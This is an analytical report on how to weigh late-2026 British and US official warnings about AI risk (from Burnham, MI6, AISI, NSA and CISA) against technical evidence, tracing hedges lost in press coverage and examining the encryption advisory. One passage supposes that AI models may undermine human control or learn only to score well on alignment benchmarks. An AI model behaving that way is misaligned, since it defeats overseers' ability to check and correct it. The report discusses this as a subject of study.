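# How much weight official warnings about AI risk deserve beside technical evidence

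## Kinds of official warning and kinds of technical evidence

An official warning about AI risk is a public statement by a government, minister, intelligence chief or state agency that a danger from AI exists or is growing. Technical evidence consists of tests, measurements, incident data or analyses whose authors describe their method well enough for others to examine it. Legislators, journalists and board members tend to see the warning first and may have to act on it before looking at any of the evidence.

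British and US officials issued five warnings about AI or cybersecurity between 30 November and 5 December 2026. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). A day later the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) asked organisations to patch their software and expose fewer systems to the internet, because attackers were using AI to break in faster. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to new encryption. On 5 December the head of Britain's foreign intelligence agency, MI6, urged AI developers to open their labs to testing, according to the Associated Press' *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic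 risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026). The same day, the FBI called for better detection of suspicious traffic and quicker repair of known weaknesses, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). Swiss, Italian, German and Canadian agencies had also raised alarms within a few days of one another, according to Otto's *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (2026).

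The requests differed a good deal in how much effort they required. Patching software sooner is sensible even if CISA has somewhat overstated the danger. An international agreement on how companies develop AI is a far bigger undertaking, and the case for it depends on claims about the future that nobody can settle from records of past incidents.

Two terms come up repeatedly in the British warnings. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so a model can lose the label within months without getting any worse. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors with little or no human direction. The idea goes back to the mathematician Irving John Good, whom Salvaggio (2026) quotes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine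 that far surpassed every human at all such activities could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Current usage is looser than Good's, which assumed a machine already superior to everyone. Salvaggio ties the term to the growing capacity of AI systems to write code without supervision. A speaker who calls recursive self-improvement close may therefore mean that AI does most of the work on its successor, or that people are no longer involved at all.

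### The institutions

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside Britain's science department. It has more than 100 technical staff, including some who held senior roles at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and priority access to the advanced models it tests. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and advises the country on defending its networks. MI5 is the domestic security service. MI6, formally the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), works abroad. In *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025*, Metreweli (2025) described the job as recruiting and running agents.

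In the United States, CISA helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. The NSA collects signals intelligence and sets security requirements for classified and military systems. The FBI investigates cyber crime and collects reports from victims. The nearest American counterpart to AISI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department. Its officials were recently told to report informally to a White House office as well, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

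The last two words of CAISSI's name can mislead. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. Federal agencies now have to write "super intelligence", or "SI", in their public communications. Most people in the field use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities, but the order does not use it that way. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, traces the order's definition of SI to the existing definition of AI in federal law. That definition covers a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people set, which would include a program that recommends films. Existing legal definitions stay the same for now, according to Dickey in *AI by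 any other name?*.

When the FBI wrote on 5 December of "SI-enabled campaigns", it meant attacks in which hackers used AI tools. The wording is not evidence of how powerful those tools were. It is also weak evidence of the writer's views, because compliance is inconsistent. Giella found both terms on a single State Department page, and "AI" in half of the twelve project names in an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence". California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using the old term.

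### Kinds of official warning

A political statement normally rests on briefings. Burnham's statement of 30 November drew on conversations with AISI and the heads of AI companies. A minister's office and officials review the text beforehand, but no outside scientist has to approve it, and the main scrutiny comes afterwards. Burnham was speaking to the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister. Political statements also often combine a description of a danger with policy announcements. The Prime Minister's Office published the warning on the same page as announcements of a new cabinet committee, a cyber security bill and £500 million of spending.

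An intelligence chief's speech can draw on secret reporting, which makes it appealing as evidence but hard to check. In the Doha speech of 5 December, Metreweli claimed that MI6 has an "unusual and privileged view" of AI. That may well be right, but only people inside government or bound by its secrecy rules could check the speech against the underlying material. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees the agency, mostly behind closed doors, and does not vet speeches.

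A threat assessment, an agency's written judgement of a danger, goes through more formal checking than a speech. It draws on several kinds of source and usually expresses its conclusions in probability terms. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which covers the threat up to 2028, combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. Its analysts work under the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the British government's office for common standards of analysis, which also maintains the official scale of probability terms. Unlike speechwriters, analysts who write under such standards have to say how likely they think something is.

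An advisory is a narrower kind of warning, in which an agency describes activity it has observed and gives advice on defence. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports that the agency responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves. It adds that only the speed and scale of the attacks had changed, not the techniques or the weaknesses exploited. The evidence comes from casework, and it is checked mainly by other agencies doing similar casework. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security contributed to the text, and CISA pointed readers to parallel notices from the FBI and the NCSC.

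Not every advisory responds to incidents. The NSA issued its notice of 2 December after AI companies told the government of discoveries about the security of some encryption systems. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office denied any "immediate and widespread threat" in a joint statement (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA did not specify which systems or discoveries it meant (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*), so outside experts could check little. Those who spoke to Geller (2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to change over quickly.

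The remaining kind is a letter or report from a state testing body. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote as AISI's directors to brief Burnham on the growing risks. Such a letter rests on the institute's own tests and on what its staff see at the companies. How closely work is checked can vary a lot within one institution. AISI has published a study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science*, where outside referees review papers before publication, while Burnham's office released the letter a day after its date. The letter has room for conclusions and a few figures in its four pages, but a reader who wants the methods has to go to the institute's research reports.

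### Kinds of technical evidence

In a capability test, researchers set a model a task under fixed conditions and record how well it does. AISI, for example, has compared the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of closed models. It found that two recent open models performed about as well as frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A test like this measures what a model can do with the tools and time the testers allow. Success is good evidence that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a more skilful tester might get better results from the same model. Neither result shows whether any criminal is using the model.

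A cyber range, a simulated computer network on which researchers test attack or defence, is somewhat closer to real conditions than a set of separate puzzles. Tests on a range can show that a model that solves such puzzles may still fail when it has to link many steps across several machines. How well the results apply to real networks depends on how closely the simulation resembles one, and particularly on whether anyone is defending the simulated network.

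Incident counts cover events outside the laboratory. Burnham told the committee that Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Such a count measures the attacks that victims noticed, reported and identified as involving AI, so it can change even if the true number of attacks doesn't. Burnham's government is bringing in a bill that would require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, which would probably raise the count by itself. It also matters whether the public gets a number. The comparison with the previous six months, as the press reported it, came without totals. CISA wrote only of "numerous" incidents, and a spokesperson declined to tell Greig (*CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal,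 state agencies*, 2026) how many federal agencies the attacks had affected.

The public depends on AI companies' own reports for facts that only insiders can see. Anthropic stated in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software, a figure no outsider could have produced. This share of code does not measure how much of the thinking Claude did, and the company chooses what to count and when to publish. Outside review helps, within limits. At Anthropic's request, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed how much AI had sped up the company's research. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, but stressed how uncertain the estimate was. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, on the ground that it might help competitors. Readers of the published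 report therefore have to rely on METR's judgement of that evidence.

A trend forecast extends a series of past measurements. AISI has tracked the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete unaided. According to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, AISI first found that this length doubled every eight months, but by February 2026 the doubling time was under five months. Over two years, doubling every eight months multiplies the length by 2^(24/8), or 8, while doubling every five months multiplies it by 2^(24/5), or about 28. Even if the past measurements are sound, a modest change in the assumed rate therefore changes the forecast more than threefold. The forecast also assumes that whatever drove the trend will continue, which the data cannot establish.

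### Where the two overlap

Some institutions produce both official warnings and technical evidence. AISI is a government body, and its directors' letter to the prime minister is an official warning by any reasonable definition. Its staff also run tests and publish the methods, which is technical evidence. When Burnham cites AISI, the public hears warnings from both, but the two warnings rest on the same findings. The NCSC mixes the two kinds within a single document, because its assessors weigh secret intelligence together with published research. Readers can look up the research, but they have to take the intelligence on trust, and it may be the main basis for the assessment.

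The sources behind the encryption warning are even harder to separate. AI companies made the disclosures, and three agencies based a public statement on them. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, then endorsed the government's call for faster change. If some of those eight had also supplied the discoveries, their support adds less than it seems to. For these reasons, who issued a document is a poor guide to how much weight it deserves. It is more useful to check whether the method behind each claim is open to inspection.

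### The order of the work

A reader who has to judge a warning can take the steps in this order:

1. Separate the claims. A single speech may contain a report of something that happened, a forecast and a demand, and these need different kinds of support.
2. Ask what the speaker was in a position to know, and what reasons the speaker had for going public.
3. Read the probability terms closely, and look at how earlier official forecasts turned out.
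4. Check the technical evidence. Cyber attacks leave incidents to count. Loss of human control over AI is largely a forecast, so the evidence for it is less direct and needs separate treatment.
5. Combine the warning with the evidence and decide what to do, allowing for the cost of a false alarm (a warning of harm that does not come) and of a miss (harm that comes without a warning).

Governments often act before anyone outside government has had time to work through such a list. Burnham announced the new cabinet committee on AI in the same statement as the warning. This report therefore covers the effect of warnings on policy separately, after the other five subjects.

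## Separating the claims inside a warning

Most sentences in an official warning are statements of observed fact, causal claims, forecasts, value judgements or calls to act. Burnham's statement to the Liaison Committee on 30 November had all five. Liam Byrne, the MP whose question prompted the statement, published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

### What could confirm or refute each kind of claim

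Observed facts concern things that have happened or are happening now. Burnham claimed one when he compared November's AI-assisted attacks with those of the previous six months. In the transcript, he compared attacks "reported to the National Cyber Security Centre", so the NCSC's records could confirm or refute his comparison. The Reuters report in The Straits Times left out the word "reported", and no register could settle that version. The Prime Minister's Office made a bolder claim about the past when its press release described frontier models as advancing "much faster than anyone expected". If that claim is taken literally, a single published forecast of the current pace would refute it.

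A causal claim is a claim that one thing brought about another, so checking it means working out what would have happened without the first. AISI's directors wrote to Burnham that companies now use AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development". But a company that releases models faster than it did last year may also have hired more researchers or bought more chips. Comparing teams that use AI heavily with similar teams that don't would give better evidence than release dates alone. Downing Street also made a causal claim when it suggested, while investigators were still at work, that AI tools had enabled the recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

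People can check a forecast afterwards if it includes an outcome, a date and a probability. Burnham's main forecast, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, had neither a date nor a probability. He was less cautious about the benefits, saying that AI would bring "huge societal gains" within the next decade. He cited AISI's letter for the danger and gave health research as an example of the gains. A reader who calls the danger unproven should hold the gains to the same standard.

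News coverage can make a forecast look like something that has already happened. The OECD's *Warnings of AI Recursive Self-Improvement and Calls for Caution* (2026) is an entry in the intergovernmental body's monitor of AI news, which separates incidents, where a system has caused harm, from hazards, where one plausibly could. The entry covers warnings by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the United Nations that advanced systems are nearing the ability to improve themselves recursively. An AI system generated the entry's text, which does not represent the OECD's official view. The text describes potential future risks, so the two warnings should not be counted as two cases of harm.

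"Humans must always retain control over AI systems", the core principle in Downing Street's press release, is a value judgement. A test can show whether people are able to shut down a particular system, and therefore whether its developer meets this norm, but not whether developers ought to meet it. That has to be settled by argument, for example over whether "always" rules out a car that brakes before its driver can react, or whether people should keep control even where handing it over would save many lives. Views on the norm are also fairly independent of views on the forecast, since someone can want humans in charge while thinking loss of control is remote, or think it likely and not mind.

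Some norms are worded as statements of fact. Downing Street wrote the first of its four guardrails in the present tense: "AI does what we want, and we can tell when it is going wrong". This is a goal, though read alone it looks like a reassuring description of current AI. AISI's letter gives reasons to doubt that developers have reached that goal.

A call to act is neither true nor false, so it is more useful to ask whether it would work, what it would cost, and whether the factual claims behind it are true. Burnham asked for independent experts, perhaps working inside the AI labs, to check how developers manage risks. Someone can oppose that request without denying the danger, for example by showing that a cheaper measure would work as well.

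### The claims in AISI's letter

Burnham read two passages of the AI Security Institute's letter to the committee, and Reuters quoted a third. The three passages contain six claims. The likely basis of each claim depends on who could have collected the evidence for it.

| Claim | Likely basis |
|---|---|
| AI capabilities are advancing rapidly | AISI's own tests |
| AI companies use AI to build their next models | Company self-reports, and what AISI's staff see at the companies |
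| Using AI in this way speeds up development | Mostly company self-reports |
| It is highly uncertain how far this will go, and whether AI could build better AI with no people involved | The directors' judgement |
| Current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and no reliable evidence shows that they will be good enough for much more capable systems | AISI's own tests and other research for the limitations; the directors' judgement for the lack of evidence |
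| AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them | The directors' judgement |

The claim about rapid progress is the easiest to check, because the AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes research of this kind and other laboratories can run similar tests. How companies use AI internally is much harder for outsiders to see. AISI's *Technical primer*, published on the day Burnham spoke, roughly describes how people and AI divide the work. AI agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and on some projects AI systems propose and test ideas of their own. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

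The directors claim that there is no reliable evidence that safety techniques will work on stronger systems, which is different from having evidence that they will fail. Good evidence that the techniques will work would refute this claim, whereas a failure in some future system would show much more than the directors claimed. An AI-generated summary above the Reuters report in The Straits Times changed "no reliable evidence" to "no reliable proof". That is a milder complaint, because engineers rarely have proof that a safety measure will work but usually have some evidence.

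The claim about control rests on judgement partly because nobody has a good way to measure it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for testing whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but training may only have taught the models to score well on them. Cotra adds that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify. The directors could therefore have tested many models and still had to rely on judgement for this claim. Classifying the claim as a judgement doesn't settle whether it is well supported.

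The wording is also unusually cautious. The directors wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI capabilities "could" outpace control, with "potentially significant" consequences. "Could" already leaves the probability open, and adding "highly uncertain" commits the directors to even less. They probably meant that they take the danger seriously and can't put a number on it. But someone who thinks the probability is 5% and someone who thinks it is 50% could both agree with the sentence, so it doesn't much help anyone who has to weigh the danger against the downsides of acting.

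### From the letter to the headlines

Within a day, several outlets had retold the claim that AI might build better AI without people. PoliticsHome published its report at 2.58 pm on 30 November. Downing Street issued its press release at 3.14 pm and the letter ten minutes later, so the earliest reporters had only Burnham's reading to go on. Later reports included Self's *Burnham* (2026) for Politics.co.uk, Woollacott's article for IT Pro the next day, and AIAIAI.FYI's *UK PM Andy Burnham warns AI could advance faster* (2026), a short summary that cites Reuters.

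| Version | Wording | The hedge "highly uncertain" |
|---|---|---|
| The letter, as Burnham read it aloud in Byrne's transcript | "How far this goes is highly uncertain", including whether AI could build better AI "without any human involvement" | Present |
| Burnham's next sentence in the transcript | It "would appear" that the prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months" | Weakened to "would appear" |
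| Summary by the Prime Minister's Office | "it looks like we could be approaching" a moment when AI development involves few people or none | Weakened to "looks like" and "could" |
| Burnham's written statement in the same press release | AI is advancing "towards systems that could build themselves without human control" | Gone; "could" remains |
| Reuters report in The Straits Times | According to AISI's letter, the prospect "has come a lot closer" | Gone from this claim |
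| Self's opening paragraphs | AI "could soon" reach a point where it improves itself | Gone; "soon" added |
| Woollacott's headline | "AI could soon operate without human control" | Gone; "soon" added |
| AIAIAI.FYI | A finding by AISI that recursive self-improvement "has sped up sharply" | Gone, and "could" with it |

Burnham kept the hedge when he read the directors' words aloud, but weakened it when he commented on them. His comment does not contradict the letter, since a prospect can come a lot closer and still be unlikely, but it adds a claim that the prospect is getting closer, which was not in the passage he had just read. Reuters then attributed the comment to AISI's letter, so a politician's impression read as a statement by a body that tests AI models. AIAIAI.FYI went further and presented it as a finding that self-improvement had accelerated, which implies that a process whose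 full form may never arrive is already under way.

The subject of the claim also changed. The directors wrote about AI building AI without human *involvement*, but Burnham's written statement described building without human *control*. A factory can run overnight with nobody inside it while its owner can still switch it off. AI development without people might lead to a loss of control, but the directors had made a separate and heavily hedged claim about that. A reader given only the merged claim can't accept that automation is close while doubting that control will fail. Woollacott's headline changed the claim further, from building AI to operating it, and plenty of software already operates for long periods without anyone supervising each step.

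The press reported AISI's sentence about control somewhat more accurately. Reuters quoted it in full, including its hedge, though the headline had only "could". PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026) also kept "could" in its headline but left out the directors' uncertainty. The Associated Press report in ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) said AISI believed the claim "though is not certain". That wording greatly weakens the hedge, since a doctor who is 95% sure of a diagnosis is also not certain, but is far from highly uncertain.

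Journalists are not always responsible when a warning is reported in stronger terms. ABC News quotes Burnham telling the committee, "We're at the tipping point", and its headline also used "at". Downing Street's press release that afternoon was more cautious, saying the world was "approaching" a tipping point. A reader who compared only the headline and the press release might wrongly accuse the headline writer of exaggerating, so it helps to find the speaker's actual words before deciding who dropped a hedge.

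### The MI6 chief's speech in Doha

Five days later Metreweli spoke at the Doha Forum. The Associated Press report of the speech contains claims about what MI6 is watching, what will happen and what people should do, and these need to be separated.

She said MI6 is tracking "emerging, potentially catastrophic risks", in which rogue actors might use AI to develop chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, or to attack critical infrastructure and the cryptography that protects the global economy. An agency can track a risk before anyone acts on it, so her statement is evidence that MI6 takes these dangers seriously, but only weak evidence that anyone has tried to use AI in these ways. Her claim that people already use AI "to accelerate conflict, and drive mistrust" was firmer because it concerned the present and examples could support it.

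Metreweli told her audience to prepare for "a period of broad, complex cyber disruption ahead". She also spoke of "imminent recursive self-improvement", but only in the opening phrase of a sentence whose main point was that the world must have mechanisms to keep AI under human oversight. Burnham's written statement likewise put AI's advance towards self-building systems in the opening clause and the tipping point in the main one. A forecast placed this way is easy to miss, because people consider whether they agree with the main point and may accept the opening phrase without considering it.

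"Imminent" is a much stronger word than the AI Security Institute (AISI) had used that week. AISI's primer defines recursive self-improvement as the full automation of AI research, with no human intervention needed. It calls the extent and speed of that automation uncertain, and warns that progress could slow down as well as speed up. Metreweli may have had secret intelligence that pointed to an earlier date, or she may have used the term more loosely. Jackson's post for the Institute for Security and Technology, *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, discusses how to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement. If AI doing most of the coding is enough to qualify, it has already happened and "imminent" understates it. Under AISI's strict definition, "imminent" is a striking forecast that needs a date and reasons.

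Some evidence suggests that this part of the speech did not come from secret sources. Metreweli wanted to stop AI from surging "beyond our ability to oversee or control them", and the AISI letter that Burnham had released on Monday refers to "the ability to oversee and control them". Her speechwriters were fairly likely working from that letter, though the overlap could be a coincidence or a common Whitehall phrase. If they were, the speech replaced the letter's "highly uncertain" with "imminent" less than a week later, perhaps without any new evidence.

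Metreweli's requests were clearer than her forecasts. She asked developers to open their labs to testing, urged them to keep humans involved in all key decisions, and said that only a collective global effort could limit the risks. Her sentence "No nation can make this exponential tech safe alone" is mainly an argument for an agreement, though it is worded as a statement of fact. Its premise is that people can use a model far from where its developer released it. This is true of models that anyone can download, but less obviously true of models that a company runs on its own computers, because a single government may have considerable power over access to them.

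News editors had to choose which of these claims to put first. The Associated Press headline had her warning of AI's "catastrophic risks", but she had said "potentially catastrophic". CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*, which used much of the same text, led with both the risks and her call for a global agreement. Someone who saw only the AP headline would think she had delivered an alarming assessment, while the CBS headline alone might make the speech seem like diplomacy.

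### Common errors

The most common mistake is to read "could" as "will". "Could" means only that an outcome is possible, and almost nothing refutes that except a demonstration that it is impossible. Readers who notice this sometimes make the opposite mistake and treat "could" as empty. A possibility of serious harm may well justify precautions, but the word alone doesn't indicate how large they should be. It helps to ask the speaker for a rough probability or, failing that, what they would have said if they thought the danger ten times less likely. If they would have said the same thing, their statement carries no information about likelihood.

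Another mistake is to treat a request for powers as a finding. Officials who ask for access to AI labs may have discovered something alarming, but they may also be asking because they can't see what they need to see. Burnham's principles of transparency and independent verification fit the second explanation at least as well as the first. In the same exchange, Byrne raised the related point that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. A request for access can be reasonable even if no one has measured the danger behind it.

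A third mistake is to announce that events have confirmed or refuted a vague warning. Metreweli's "period of broad, complex cyber disruption" has no start date, end date or threshold, so it will look prescient after a bad month, and after a quiet one her supporters can say that the disruption is still ahead. The NCSC's advice, as Reuters summarised it in The Straits Times, is somewhat more definite because it includes a date and a target: Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years. But two years without an attack would not show that the advice was wrong, because it can be sensible to prepare for an attack that never comes.

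One remedy is to restate the warning as a forecast that can be checked. Metreweli's might become a prediction that the NCSC will record more serious incidents in the twelve months after the speech than in the twelve months before it. She might say this isn't what she meant, which would be useful to know. If she would accept no version with a date and a threshold, readers should treat her words as a general call for readiness and leave them out of any count of right and wrong forecasts.

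### The case for plain language

Officials have a reasonable case for dropping the hedges in public. Most people take in only a sentence or two of what a prime minister says. Voters and company directors who hear "highly uncertain" may conclude that they can safely do nothing, although uncertainty about a severe danger is often a good reason to prepare. Hedges can also serve the speaker more than the audience, because an official who says that something could happen, with high uncertainty, can't be proved wrong.

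But an unhedged forecast is a different claim from a hedged one, and the evidence often doesn't support it. If AI progress slows, people will remember that officials called self-improvement imminent, and they will discount the next warning even if it is better supported. Plain language also doesn't require certainty. "We don't know whether AI will soon improve itself without us, and we want to be ready if it does" is as plain as anything Burnham or Metreweli said. Even a headline can include the uncertainty. "AI could outrun human control, say 'highly uncertain' UK testers" is shorter than the one PoliticsHome ran.

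For forecasts the reply seems to me the stronger argument, whereas norms and instructions lose nothing by being blunt.

Burnham read out the directors' doubts about what AI will be able to do, and was still able to say flatly that humans have to remain in control. An estimate can also be blunt even when it is uncertain. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. That is one person's belief and may be badly wrong, but readers who disagree know exactly what they are disagreeing with.

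## What officials can know, and what they have reason to say

Officials sometimes base claims in a warning on material that only insiders have seen, as Metreweli may have done in using the word "imminent". Readers who can't see that material can still ask what the official could have seen that the public has not, and what the official gains or risks by warning.

### What insiders can see

Officials learn about AI from secret intelligence, confidential reports by victims of cyber attacks, briefings by AI companies and tests of models that the public can't yet use. These sources support some claims better than others. Intelligence analysts often distinguish secrets, which somebody knows and a spy could steal, from mysteries, which nobody knows yet. Whether a hostile state is using AI to plan attacks is a secret, and MI6 may well know more about it than any academic. But it's mostly a mystery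 whether AI will soon build better AI without people, because although the companies hold some relevant secrets, such as the results of their own experiments, their researchers still have to guess what comes next. So an intelligence chief's access is a good reason to believe her reports of hostile plans, but a much weaker one to believe her forecast of the technology.

Tests of unreleased models give governments more direct evidence about the technology, but governments can lose access to the models. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Britain's AISI had typically tested such models before release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked both companies to keep these models from AISI until US authorities had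 tested them. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. A senior US official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's record of early testing, unless US agencies had usually tested models first and still left AISI some time to test them before release.

The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners saw the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). If that was the real reason, someone in the administration presumably thought the models might find vulnerabilities in those systems. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request to hold the models back from British testers, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing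 of AI models* (2026).

The request never shut AISI out completely, because anyone can test a model that is on sale. Early access mainly gives a government time to act before criminals get the same model. AISI's directors had probably regained early access by the time they wrote to Burnham, seven weeks after the reported reversal. But a foreign government was able to interrupt AISI's work, so readers of any AISI finding should check which models the institute tested and when.

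### A warning without its evidence

On 2 December the US government issued a warning in a joint statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA, and withheld the evidence for it. The statement said that the AI companies' discoveries affected "some cryptography currently in use", but that the agencies' current assessment was that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that seem to require too much computation for an attacker to solve. Steve Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, gives the history in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). The security of RSA, a method from 1978, probably depends on how hard it is to factor large numbers. Elliptic curve cryptography is newer and does the same job with shorter keys. Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, would threaten both,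 so the US standards body NIST ran an open process to choose replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, and published the first of them in 2024.

The agencies' sentence about an "immediate and widespread" threat rules out less than it seems to. It would still be true if the threat were immediate but limited to the few organisations rich enough to carry out the attack, or widespread but some years away. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, suggested that the attack might be barely practical now and become cheaper later.

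Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, also tried to work out which encryption had weakened. In separate guidance, the NSA had told operators of classified and military systems to look for a list of methods that included every elliptic curve except two large ones, but not RSA. The list therefore covered the 256-bit curves that protect much ordinary web traffic, and Valsorda concluded that these were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also inferred that the attack needs no quantum computer, because a new quantum method would pose no great threat without a big advance in building the machines, and the agencies mentioned no such advance.

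Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, read the same list with less confidence. The NSA's 2025 guidance had already specified the larger of those curves and long RSA keys, so the agency might well have written the same list without any new attack. This is a strong objection, because the list is very weak evidence of an attack if the NSA would have written it anyway. But Valsorda also cited the NSA's decision to let operators combine old and new methods in a way it had always advised against, apparently because that combination is the most widely available. It is hard to see why the agency would do this unless it was in a hurry, though the concession doesn't identify the weak algorithm.

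On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in current use, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026). He said it was "not in the same ballpark" as a paper Anthropic had published on 30 November, which many people had thought caused the alarm. That paper described a theoretical attack on post-quantum methods, and Bellovin joked that the attack would need a quantum computer larger than the universe.

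Then on 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies did not name the algorithms and said they would not publish their methods.

People with partial knowledge added to the confusion. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that P-256, one of the 256-bit curves, was "broken", though he noted that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said the firm had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects both remarks. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*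 (Shostack, 2026) reports that Prince later softened his advice, telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines. He may have overstated the danger at first, or someone may have asked him to say less. The NSA was still accepting RSA as a stopgap, which is some evidence that AI had made no breakthrough in factoring.

On 3 December, experts told Geller that they saw no evidence of AI having cracked modern encryption. They were not wrong, since a weakness can fall well short of a crack. But their remark was no reason to feel reassured, because the agencies had withheld the evidence, and outsiders would probably have seen none whether the flaw was trivial or severe.

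Insiders' actions are more informative than their descriptions of the risk. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, which will require money and staff time. The NCSC, which had classified information, pointed organisations back to its existing timetable. Under that timetable, as Hurst describes it, organisations should finish the most important work by the start of 2031. The later date might mean that British officials were less worried, but changing it would also have given adversaries information, and many organisations may be unable to move faster.

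By 8 December a reader without any technical details could be confident that the weaknesses were real, and fairly confident that an attack on most people's data was not already under way. It was reasonable to guess that the 256-bit curves were the weak part, but outsiders could not say how much security those curves had lost or what an attack would cost. Hurst argues that organisations don't need to settle this before acting, because the remedy was already overdue. How soon they need it depends on how long their secrets must be kept. Bellovin does not much mind who reads his Amazon purchases in 75 years, but the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for that long, so it has to worry about adversaries who record traffic now and decrypt it decades later.

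### What a speaker gains by warning

An agency that warns about AI risk may gain powers. On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA was weighing sweeping restrictions on how AI companies research cryptography. Two anonymous sources cited in Geo News' version of the report, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), said the rules might require security clearances for people doing sensitive work and give the NSA a first look at significant findings. They said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the agency's request. Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA pushed back two days later.

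If Reuters' sources were right, the NSA stood to gain control over research it was publicly calling dangerous. The dates are some evidence against this being the reason for the warning. Anthropic's pause began in October and Google's work stopped in November, so the agency had obtained those pauses without any public alarm. It might still want public support for formal rules, which would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s.

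The NSA also had a reason to keep quiet. It breaks codes as well as protecting them, and telling everyone to abandon the weak methods gives up the advantage of knowing about a flaw that nobody else does. But two companies and at least one ally already knew, and the agency has to protect classified American networks, so it gave up less than it seems. Soghoian asks whether the NSA had found the weaknesses years earlier and said nothing, a question only people with classified access can answer.

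Money is another motive. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI-driven attacks and called for urgent investment in resilience. Most of that investment would presumably go into the organisations' own systems, so the motive is weaker than if the NCSC had asked for a bigger budget. Still, an agency can defend its budget more easily when people think its subject is urgent.

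Officials also want to avoid blame. They may face an inquiry if they stay silent before a serious attack, but may only look foolish for a while if they warn of one that never comes. This tends to produce frequent, vaguely worded warnings. People stop listening after frequent false alarms, but the official's successor may be the one who has to deal with that.

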